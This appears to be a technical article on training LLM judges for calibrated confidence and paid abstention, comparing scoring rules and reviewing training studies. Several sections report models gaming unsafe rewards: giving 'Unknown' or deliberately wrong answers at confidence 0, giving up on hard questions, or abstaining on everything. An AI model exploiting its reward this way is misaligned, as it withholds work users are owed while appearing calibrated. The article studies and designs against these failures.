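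Hartline and colleagues propose a better measure. It splits the forecasts into two groups at a randomly chosen confidence level, adds up the errors p − y within each group, squares the two totals, and averages the result over all possible splits. Its expected value has one part that is zero for honest reports and another that no report can change, so honesty is optimal when the forecaster submits all its forecasts together. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when results arrive between forecasts, no measure can be perfectly truthful and still reliably separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters. It also shows how to come extremely close, partly by adding a small amount of squared error, which is the Brier score.

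Using the Brier score from the start is simpler for training a judge, because it applies to one verdict at a time. Haghtalab and colleagues exclude proper scores from their list of good calibration measures because even perfect forecasts don't bring them to zero. For example, a forecaster who honestly gives each fair coin toss a 50% chance of heads always has a Brier score of 0.25. This leftover amount is harmless in a reward if the verdict is fixed, because changing the stated confidence can't reduce it. But the judge also chooses the verdict, and Lu and colleagues show that a predictor can sometimes lower a calibration error by naming a less likely answer. They prevent this with a small penalty for wrong answers, much like adding a correctness reward.

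### Choosing between Brier, log and spherical scores

The spherical score is a third strictly proper rule. It divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), so it always lies between 0 and 1. The next table shows the loss for a wrong verdict under each rule, using 1 minus the spherical score as that rule's loss.

| Stated confidence in a wrong verdict | Brier | Log | Spherical |
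|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.293 |
| 0.90 | 0.810 | 2.303 | 0.890 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 4.605 | 0.990 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.908 | 0.999 |

The Brier and spherical losses can't exceed 1, so raising a mistaken report from 0.99 to 0.999 adds almost nothing to the loss. Under the log score, it adds 2.3. The spherical score, unlike the log score, puts the most emphasis on beliefs near 0.5, where its curvature is 2.8, compared with only 1 at certainty. It suits a developer who cares mostly about whether the judge can tell an even chance from a modest advantage.

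If false certainty is the main danger, this favours the log score. Under the log score, a judge that reports 0.999 when its true chance of being right is 0.95 loses 0.148 more on average than if it had reported 0.95. That is about 23 times what it loses by reporting 0.75 when the true chance is 0.70. Under the Brier score, the two misreports lose almost the same amount. However, answer keys contain mistakes, and the log score penalises a confident judge more heavily for them. If the judge reports 0.999 for a correct verdict that the key marks wrong, its log loss is as large as for ten verdicts honestly reported at 0.5, while its Brier loss is as large as for four.

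The choice of scoring rule also matters when developers use gradient descent to train a model that outputs a probability directly. If the model gives 0.99 to a wrong answer, the gradient on its logit (the raw score that is converted into the probability) is 0.99 under the log score but only about 0.02 under the Brier score. Training with the Brier score is therefore slow to correct a model that is confidently wrong.

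Two recent projects train typed decision models, which are of this kind, on the sum of the log and Brier losses. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, whose model also served as a judge, note that the log loss depends only on the probability of the correct option and punishes confident errors heavily, while the Brier loss considers every option and is bounded. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, add that the bounded Brier loss keeps a few mislabelled examples from dominating, though this protection is only partial because the log loss is unbounded. The combination is sound because a sum of proper rules is proper, but other combinations may not be sound. For example, Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, show that a measure based on the worst case over all proper scores can reward a forecaster for hedging.

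Because one report of 1.00 can produce an infinite loss, developers who use the log score usually have to clip it. There are two ways to do this, and only one keeps the rule proper:

- **Clip the confidence.** Treat anything above 0.99 as 0.99 and anything below 0.01 as 0.01. For beliefs between these limits, the honest report is still the unique best one. A judge with a belief of 0.995 can say 0.995 or 1.00 and earn the same, so the rule is no longer strictly proper at the extremes. The largest possible loss is 4.6.
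- **Clip the score.** Suppose no loss can exceed 2. A judge with a belief of 0.7 then has an expected loss of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 if it claims certainty, and 0.611 if it is honest. Claiming certainty is better, and it is better for all higher beliefs too. With a limit of 5, the same thing happens to judges that are more than about 98% sure.

Clipping the score removes part of the penalty for being confidently wrong but leaves the full bonus for being confidently right. A reward limit elsewhere in the training software would have the same effect if it cut off the largest log losses.

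### Rating scales

Many judges rate answers on a scale, such as 1 to 5, and state a probability for each rating. The Brier and log scores can be used here too, but they ignore the order of the ratings. Suppose the reference label is 4. One judge puts 0.5 on 4 and 0.5 on 5, while another puts 0.5 on 4 and 0.5 on 1. Under either rule, the two reports get the same score.

The ranked probability score takes the order into account. It turns the rating into a series of yes-or-no questions (is it at most 1, at most 2, at most 3, at most 4?) and adds up the Brier scores:

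RPS = Σ (F_k − O_k)²

Here F_k is the stated probability that the rating is at most k, and O_k is 1 if the reference label is at most k and 0 otherwise. With a label of 4, the values of O_k are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The first judge's probabilities are 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, for a score of 0.25. The second judge's are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for a score of 0.75, which is three times as bad. The score is strictly proper because each F_k is scored with a strictly proper rule, and together the F_k determine the probability of every rating.

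A simpler alternative is to compute the average rating from the judge's reported probabilities and penalize its squared distance from the label. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, because any report with the same average as the honest one scores equally well. A judge that is certain of a 3 would get the same penalty for a given label as one that expects a 1 or a 5 with equal probability, although the second should probably ask for help.

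Statisticians disagree about whether a scoring rule should give credit for near misses. Gneiting and Raftery quote one who held that only the probability near the true value should count, and report that atmospheric scientists have argued otherwise. Antunes and colleagues combine the ranked score with the log score for ordered scales, but say future tests are needed to show whether including the ranked score helps.

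### A reward that needs no stated number

A judge doesn't have to write a confidence to have one. When a language model is about to write "A" or "B", it assigns a probability to each, and developers with access to the model can read these probabilities. Antunes and colleagues describe a reward that makes them honest, which they found in an open-source decision model. The model samples a verdict a according to its probabilities p. The reward is

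r_a = c_a − p_a

where c_a is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p_a is the probability the model gave it. A right verdict with probability 0.7 earns 0.3, and a wrong one with probability 0.99 earns −0.99.

Suppose A is right in 70% of cases that look alike to the judge, but the judge gives A a probability of 0.9. When it samples A, its average reward is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. When it samples B, its average reward is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Training therefore makes B more likely. When A's probability reaches 0.7, both average rewards are zero and training no longer favours either answer. With a plain correctness reward, the average would be 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B throughout training, so A's probability would keep rising towards 1.

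The general proof takes one line. Basic policy-gradient training changes the model in the direction of the reward times ∇ log p_a, the change that makes the sampled verdict more likely. Averaged over verdicts, this is

Σ p_a(c_a − p_a)∇ log p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a)∇p_a = −½∇ Σ (p_a − c_a)²

The first step uses the identity p_a ∇ log p_a = ∇p_a. The last sum is the Brier score over all possible verdicts, so on average the training reduces the Brier score, at half the rate of direct gradient descent on it.

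The proof treats p_a in the reward as a fixed number at each step, so the honest probability need not earn the highest average reward. At the honest probability of 0.7, the average reward is zero. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.6 instead, the average reward rises to 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. A developer who saved several versions of the judge and kept the one with the highest average reward would therefore favour a judge that hedges. The Brier score is a better guide for choosing between versions.

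Antunes and colleagues don't use this reward. When the right answer is known, developers can train on a proper score directly and avoid the noise of sampling. The reward is more useful when they learn only whether the chosen option was right, as when an office sends a document to the wrong department and never finds out which one was right. A judge choosing between two answers is rarely in that position, since learning that A is wrong also shows that B is right. The method is also harder to apply to a judge that reasons in writing before it decides. Its reasoning may already have settled on A by the time it writes "A", so the probability of that last word can be close to 1 even if a second attempt would have ended in B.

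## Can one reward pay for both the right verdict and honest confidence?

A strictly proper score rewards honest confidence in a given verdict, but a judge in training also chooses the verdict, and it can choose one whose outcome is easy to predict. An honest judge's expected Brier penalty is q(1 − q), where q is the probability that its verdict is right. The penalty is zero when the verdict is certain to be right and also when it is certain to be wrong. A judge can rarely be sure of being right, but it can easily guarantee a wrong verdict by writing "unknown", or by naming answer C when the choice is between A and B. If it then states confidence 0, it gets a perfect Brier score and ECE even though its verdicts are useless.

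In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a question-answering model that had reached 63% accuracy with a correctness reward and continued training it with the Brier penalty as the only reward. Accuracy fell to zero because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0.

A judge that can only say "A" or "B" has less opportunity to do this. If it believes there is a 0.95 probability that A is better, it can report "A, 0.95" or "B, 0.05" and expect the same penalty. A pure Brier reward therefore gives it no reason to choose either answer over the other.

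### Adding the reward for being right

The remedy that Damani and colleagues propose is to put the correctness reward back. With y as the outcome (1 or 0) and p as the stated confidence, the joint reward is

y − (p − y)²

A right verdict given with confidence p earns 1 − (1 − p)², which is never below 0, and a wrong one earns −p², which is never above 0. So a wrong verdict never earns more than a right one, whatever the confidence in each.

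The proof that this reward pays for both things has two steps. For any given verdict, only the Brier penalty depends on the stated confidence, so honesty is still the best report. An honest judge therefore has an expected reward of

q − q(1 − q) = q²

This rises with q, so the best verdict is the one most likely to be right.

Other proper scores can replace the Brier penalty if the correctness reward is large enough. Let the penalty be L(p, 1) for a right verdict and L(p, 0) for a wrong one, and let a right verdict earn λ. The honest judge's expected reward is then

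W(q) = λq − qL(q, 1) − (1 − q)L(q, 0)

and its slope is λ − [L(q, 1) − L(q, 0)]. (A change in q also changes the stated confidence, but near the honest report this has no first-order effect on the expected penalty, so those terms cancel.) The judge never gains from a less likely verdict as long as the slope stays at or above zero. For the Brier penalty, the bracket is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the log penalty, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0. No finite reward for being right can cover that.

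### What the joint reward did in training

Damani and colleagues tested the joint reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model, Qwen2.5-7B, eight paragraphs per question and removed one or both relevant ones from two thirds of the 20,000 training questions, so that it would often lack what it needed. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong and stated a confidence. They trained it with GRPO, and trained a second copy with correctness as the only reward.

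| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six unfamiliar sets | ECE, six unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Joint reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The joint reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point and removed almost all of the calibration error. The result was weaker on unfamiliar questions, where ECE was 0.21 instead of 0.46. At that level, a user still couldn't take a stated confidence of 0.8 to mean an 80% chance of being right. When the team sampled the model repeatedly, it also sometimes gave high confidence to two answers that couldn't both be right.

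The written analysis was not the main cause of the improvement. When the team told the jointly trained model to skip it, the ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When they told the correctness-only model to write an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The joint reward helped some models more than others, lowering the ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2 but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

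The team also tried the log penalty, which by their theorem can give a model an incentive to answer wrongly. In a toy task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt allowed it to answer "−1" with confidence 0. With the log penalty, the model learned to do this almost every time and its accuracy was 0, compared with 34.4% with the Brier penalty. On HotpotQA, the log penalty caused no such collapse and accuracy was 59.5%, so the incentive doesn't always lead a model to answer wrongly.

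### When does a wrong answer pay?

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe from deliberate wrong answers. They let the reward for a right answer, f(c), and for a wrong one, g(c), be any smooth functions of the stated confidence c. A reward is safe if it meets these conditions:

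- As c rises, f never falls and g never rises.
- At every c, c × f′(c) + (1 − c) × g′(c) = 0. For a model whose true chance of being right is c, the expected gain from claiming slightly more then exactly balances the expected loss.
- As c approaches 0, f is at least as high as g.

The last condition guards against deliberate errors. Under the joint reward, a model that states confidence 0 gets 0 whether its answer is right or wrong. If a developer doubles the Brier penalty, a right answer with confidence 0 earns 1 − 2 = −1, while a wrong one still earns 0. A model that is probably wrong can then earn more by choosing an answer it is sure is wrong and stating confidence 0. The slope of the honest model's expected reward is f − g, which is smallest at confidence 0 because f can only rise from there and g can only fall, so it is enough to check that point. The Brier penalty is therefore safe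 only up to a weight of 1, which is the weight the joint reward uses.

The model doesn't need to know the right answer to exploit an unsafe reward. If its best attempt has a 40% chance of being right, it can lower that chance as far as zero by writing gibberish some or all of the time. With the doubled Brier penalty, giving up earns more reward on average when the best attempt is less than 50% likely to be right. With a full log penalty, the threshold is about 65%. Tan and colleagues point out that a developer may miss this, because a model can give up on some questions while its overall accuracy rises.

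They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with many different rewards. This is how often it was right on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
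| Correctness minus 0.19 × log penalty | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Brier or log penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Brier and log penalties alone drove accuracy to almost zero on all four datasets in the study. With the doubled Brier penalty, the model gave 16% fewer right answers on easy questions than the correctness-only model, 45% fewer on medium ones and 54% fewer on hard ones, as one would expect if it gave up where it was least likely to succeed. Late in training, some of its responses under unsafe rewards were just "Unknown" with confidence 0.

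The doubled penalty wiped out accuracy on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but hardly changed it on BigMath, another mathematics set. The model rewarded only for correctness solved just 32% of BigMath's hard problems, so giving up would have earned more reward on many of them. Tan and colleagues don't know what determines whether a model finds this loophole. So seeing no harm from an unsafe reward on one dataset is weak evidence that it will be harmless on another.

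A log penalty can be safe in practice if its weight is small. At a weight of 0.19, the last condition fails only for confidences below 1 in 203, and a developer can clip the stated confidence at that value. The trained model showed no sign of giving up.

### Rewards that lean one way

Under every safe reward, a model does best by reporting its honest confidence, but the rewards differ in how much they penalize a misstatement. Tan and colleagues order a range of them by whether they penalize overclaiming or underclaiming more. The next table applies their formulas to a model that has a 0.8 chance of being right but states 0.9 or 0.7. The numbers in the names set how unequally each reward treats the two errors.

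| Reward | Expected loss from stating 0.9 | Expected loss from stating 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.0010 | 0.0012 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.0219 | 0.0162 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.0386 | 0.0189 |

The hybrid reward is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 0.99 confidence scores −3.6, so the penalty for overclaiming is about twice the penalty for underclaiming in this example. Overconfidence-1000 is safe in theory, but its penalties are so small that it is almost a plain correctness reward.

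None of this would matter for a perfect learner, but real models can't estimate their chances of being right exactly, and their errors tended to go in the direction the reward penalized less. Across three small models, average confidence mostly fell relative to accuracy as the rewards shifted from favoring overconfidence to favoring caution. Models rewarded only for correctness were the most overconfident. The main exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had the wrong format.

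The hybrid reward sometimes led to lower accuracy than rewarding correctness alone. On DeepMath's easy problems, Qwen2.5-3B was right 33% of the time with the hybrid and 53% with correctness only, even though the hybrid never makes a wrong answer advantageous. So a reward that meets the safety conditions may still teach the task less well.

### The same sums for a judge

All these experiments trained models to answer questions. The following calculation, which isn't from either paper, applies the papers' formulas to a judge. It compares an honest verdict with a non-answer that has confidence 0 and that the grader always marks wrong. The non-answer earns 0 under every reward in the table.

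| Belief in the best verdict | Correctness minus Brier | Brier penalty doubled | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |

In the earlier example with 100 cases, the judge had a belief of 0.60 on the 40 unclear ones. It would still decide those cases under the doubled Brier penalty, but under the log penalty it would earn more by giving up on all 40, including the 24 it would have got right.

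When a judge chooses between two answers, its belief in the one it favors is at least 0.5, so under the doubled Brier penalty a non-answer never has a higher expected reward than an honest verdict. On a five-point scale, however, its belief in the most likely rating can be as low as 0.2. At 0.4, the honest rating has an expected reward of −0.08, which is lower than the reward for a non-answer.

Penalizing non-answers heavily, say with a reward of −1, closes the loophole when the judge chooses between two answers, but not when it rates on a five-point scale. With two answers, a judge that reports its confidence honestly gets the same expected penalty for either verdict, so the correctness reward always favors the likelier one. This holds even with the log penalty. On a five-point scale, if an answer clearly deserves a 4 or a 5, the judge can rate it 1 with confidence 0. This rating is valid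 but certain to be wrong, so it earns 0, just as the non-answer did. It is also more harmful than a non-answer if someone later uses the ratings and ignores the confidence. Similarly, a judge that may say "tie" can use that verdict in the same way if the reference labels contain no ties. In these cases, the weight on the penalty has to be chosen to close the loophole, and a weight of 1 is safe for the Brier score.

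A reward that offers a stated price for declining to answer changes these sums, and paid abstention needs a separate analysis.

### Should the verdict and the confidence be trained separately?

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove that a joint reward for correctness and calibration pushes a model in conflicting directions if the model is overconfident and its confident responses are right more often than its doubtful ones. Training the model to be right makes its confident responses more common, which raises average confidence, but calibration requires average confidence to fall.

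However, their short proof treats accuracy as a fixed target for confidence, even though training changes accuracy. Suppose half the responses are right, with right responses stating a confidence of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.85. Average confidence is 0.90, which exceeds accuracy by 0.40. If training raises accuracy to 60%, average confidence rises to 0.91, but the gap shrinks to 0.31. So when accuracy can change, getting better at the task reduces overconfidence. The two goals could still conflict in practice, because a reward that depends on the stated confidence adds noise to the signal about the reasoning. Ma and colleagues did see larger swings in the training updates with the joint reward.

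Their alternative splits each response in two. The correctness reward changes only the reasoning and the answer, and a separate reward changes only the stated confidence. The confidence target mixes whether this response was right with the share of correct responses to the same question. On five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B reached 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 with this method, against 56.5% and 0.139 with the joint reward. When the team removed the split but kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE doubled to 0.258.

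Damani and colleagues had tried something similar, applying a Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy was 62.0%, the same as with the joint reward, but calibration error (ECE) was higher, at 0.08 instead of 0.03. They suggest that learning both tasks together may help. Their split version differs from Ma and colleagues' method, though, because it started from a model that had already finished its correctness training, while Ma and colleagues train both parts at once.

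Tan and colleagues object that the confidence reward in the split method is not proper. It penalizes the absolute difference between the confidence and the target, which rewards exaggeration. For example, a model might be right 70% of the time on a question and unable to tell its right responses from its wrong ones. If the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is 0.85 for a right response and 0.35 for a wrong one. The average target is 0.70, but the model gets the smallest average absolute difference by stating a confidence of 0.85. Squaring the difference would fix this, so the objection isn't an argument against the split itself.

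Three other groups have since run the joint reward on their own set-ups: Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, and Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*. They disagree about its cost in accuracy:

| Study and model (mathematics) | Correctness only | Joint reward | Split method |
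|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| Ni and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 63.8% | 53.9% | 58.8% |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | not tested |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | not tested |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | not tested |

The drop in accuracy under the joint reward ranges from zero to ten percentage points, even for the same model. Part of the drop comes from asking the model to state its confidence. When Ma and colleagues asked this of their correctness-only model, its accuracy fell from 60.4% to 57.4%, so the joint reward accounts for less than a point. The same request lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 60.2% in Ni and colleagues' test, but a gap of six points remained. Some of the test sets are also tiny. Ma and colleagues' most striking difference, 32.8% against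 41.6%, is on a competition with 30 problems.

The split method does not clearly produce better confidence either. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, its ECE was lower on mathematics (0.122 against 0.145) but slightly higher on unfamiliar tasks (0.324 against 0.312). Ni and colleagues found its calibration worse on both mathematics (0.139 against 0.105) and factual questions (0.483 against 0.354). This evidence suggests that the joint reward can seriously reduce accuracy in some set-ups, but it does not show that splitting the response is always necessary. A developer can check whether the joint reward reduces their judge's accuracy by training a second copy on correctness only and comparing the two on easy and hard cases separately.

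Lee and Lee propose a different fix. Their model states one confidence in its reasoning and another in its answer. The reward adds a penalty when the two differ on a right answer, or when confidence in the reasoning is high on a wrong one. This recovered much of the lost accuracy and lowered the ECE on unfamiliar tasks from 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B. But the extra terms make the reward improper. If both terms have a weight of 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by stating about 0.48 for its answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the reward pushing the model to understate its confidence, which helps if the model is overconfident on unfamiliar tasks.

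A sound joint reward can also have no visible effect on confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* describes several lightly tuned attempts with Qwen3-14B. In the longest, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 training steps, while accuracy moved between 69% and 81%. One explanation, from Wang and colleagues, is that reinforcement learning can only reward numbers the model produces, and low ones are rare. Before training, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. They first trained the model on examples with confidences spread across the whole range, then applied the joint reward. The ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on unfamiliar tasks, with slightly higher accuracy on both. This preparation also helped the split method. GRPO's way of comparing responses can introduce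 other distortions, even when the reward is sound.

Ni and colleagues conclude that confidence doesn't need reinforcement learning. Even in the split method, both rewards change the same model's parameters, so one can still interfere with the other. They train the model only for correctness. They use the graded responses from that training to teach a small separate network to predict from the model's internal states whether a response is right. The main model's accuracy is unaffected. The network's ECE was 0.096 on mathematics and between 0.10 and 0.13 on factual questions, depending on the training target. This would be enough for a judge if its developer only needs a number for deciding which verdicts to check. But the method requires access to the model's internals, and it doesn't make the judge's own statements about its confidence any more reliable.

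## Does paying a judge to abstain produce honesty or evasion?

A judge can act on its doubt without stating a number if the developer lets it abstain. Suppose a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one loses L and abstaining earns r. If the judge has probability q of being right, its expected reward for giving a verdict is

q × 1 − (1 − q) × L = (1 + L)q − L

This is more than r, the reward for abstaining, when

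q > (r + L)/(1 + L)

The rule is called Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1957 when a character-recognition machine should decline to identify a character. Test takers face the same choice between answering and abstaining on exams with negative marking.

In the example with 100 cases, r = 0 and L = 1 put the threshold at 0.50. The judge decides every case and earns an average of (81 − 19)/100 = 0.62 per case. With L = 3 the threshold is 0.75, so the judge decides the 60 clear cases and abstains on the 40 unclear ones. It earns (57 − 3 × 3)/100 = 0.48, while deciding every case would earn 0.24.

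For a judge that maximizes its reward, only the threshold matters. Setting r = 0.5 and L = 1 also gives a threshold of 0.75, and so does giving a credit of 0.75 for abstaining and no penalty for errors.

Chow's later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), shows how to calculate the error rate from how abstentions increase as the threshold rises. When the threshold passes t, the judge withholds the verdicts to which it assigns probability t of being right, and a share 1 − t of those would have been wrong. In the example, a threshold just above 0.60 makes the judge withhold 40 verdicts, of which 24 would have been right and 16 wrong.

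This relation is a useful test of whether abstention is honest. If a developer raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.75, between 50% and 75% of the verdicts the judge newly withholds would have been right if its abstention is honest. A higher share means the judge is abstaining where it should decide, and a lower share means it was guessing too often before the change.

### When the payment is too generous

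Suppose a user gains 1 from a right verdict, loses 1 from a wrong one and gets nothing from an abstention. The developer sets L = 1 but pays the judge r to abstain, which puts the threshold at (1 + r)/2. In the example, the payments have these effects:

| Payment r | Threshold | Cases decided | Judge's average reward | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
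| 0.30 | 0.65 | 60 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 60 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.975 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

As with the fixed credit for "unsure", the judge gets more reward as it becomes less useful. But it reports nothing false, and it evades because the threshold doesn't match how bad a wrong answer is for the user compared with no answer.

### What models did when abstaining paid

Telling a model the penalty for an error has little effect. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and science, and warned them that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Kalai and colleagues saw a somewhat larger response to stated penalties, but still much too small a one.

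Training on the payments works better. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and the payment for "I don't know" differed between runs:

| Payment for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
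| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the payment from −1 to 0 cost 3.7 right answers per 100 questions and prevented 20.1 wrong ones, which is a good trade for almost any user. Raising it again to 0.5 cost 6.1 right answers and prevented only 3.6 wrong ones. About 63% of the answers given up in this last step would have been right, which is within the range of 50% to 75% that Chow's rule predicts. (The runs produced separate models, so these are comparisons of totals and not of the same answers.)

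Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. But they measure balance by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which is the same as the training reward when abstaining scores 0. If an abstention counts as half a right answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining scores higher, by about 52 to 49.

In their results, the questions closest to a judge's work are those that name two candidates, such as "Which is larger, A or B?" The untrained model got 39.8% of these wrong and abstained on 10.7%. After training with a reward of 0 for abstaining, it got 16.5% wrong and abstained on 14.6%. Most of the drop in wrong answers therefore came from more right answers, which rose from 49.5% to 68.9%.

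Mohamadi and colleagues kept the reward for abstaining at 0 and varied the penalty for errors. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on puzzles about islanders who each either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong, and abstained on about 10% of easy puzzles and 60% of hard ones.

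They repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on difficult competition problems from MATH. A penalty of 1 lowered the error rate from 11.4% to 6.25% and reduced right answers by only about one per 100 problems. Raising the penalty to 10 lowered the error rate further to 2.75%, but the share of right answers fell from 87.6% to about 63%. The model lost roughly seven right answers for each additional error it avoided. This is still consistent with Chow's rule, under which a model facing a penalty of 10 should abstain unless it is more than 91% sure. A user who considers errors less serious than that penalty implies would call the same behavior evasive.

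The most direct study of the payment itself is from Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option and a penalty of 1 for errors. The figures are percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

| Payment for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
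|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The same reward for abstaining had very different effects on the two models. At a reward of 0, Granite abstained on 78% of the questions and Qwen on 16%. Abstaining more often as the reward rose from −0.25 to 0 was, on average, the better choice for Granite, even if it looks evasive. About 44% of the answers it gave up would have been right, so giving them would have earned less than abstaining. At a reward of 0.3, Granite abstained on every question, which was also nearly the best response. It earned 0.30 per question, while the version trained with a reward of 0 would have earned 0.32. That gap is too small to be meaningful, because with only about 100 test questions each percentage has a standard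 error of up to five points.

Chow's rule takes the chance of being right as given, but training can raise it. On mathematics problems, a copy of Granite trained with an abstention reward of −0.25 never abstained and got 66% right. Jha and colleagues first taught another copy to say "I don't know" to questions the original model had failed, then trained it with an abstention reward of 0. It abstained on 96% of the problems and got 2% right. Under the second copy's reward scheme, the first copy would have averaged 0.32 per problem, while the second averaged about 0. The second copy probably abstained on many problems it could have learned to solve. This is a reason to introduce an abstention reward for a judge only after its verdicts have stopped improving.

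Training can also teach a model to abstain on everything when that isn't the best policy. Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle-solving model did this when trained with a penalty of 20, and scored 0. Their model trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.559 per puzzle even if scored with the penalty of 20. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) examines this kind of collapse, which comes from the training algorithm rather than the incentive.

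### Can one model follow any threshold?

A model trained with a single penalty for errors suits only users with a particular tolerance for errors. To serve other users, developers can state a confidence threshold t in the prompt, vary it during training and set the penalty for errors to t/(1 − t). Answering is then worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t.

Wu, Liu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The model's abstention rate hardly depended on the threshold in the prompt, and it refused too often even when told that errors carried no penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a similar model that did respond to the stated penalty, but only weakly.

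In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to how GRPO scales rewards. The standard version subtracts the group's average from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. If six of eight responses are right and two are wrong, the right ones get a value of 0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73, whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty affects these values only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

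They removed the division. Because the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1, they also scaled down the rewards for high thresholds as training went on. The resulting model was the first to clearly follow a threshold in its prompt. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its average abstention rate over eight test sets rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. But accuracy should be at least 90% at a threshold of 0.9, so the model was still overconfident where errors were penalized most.

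### From many thresholds to a proper score

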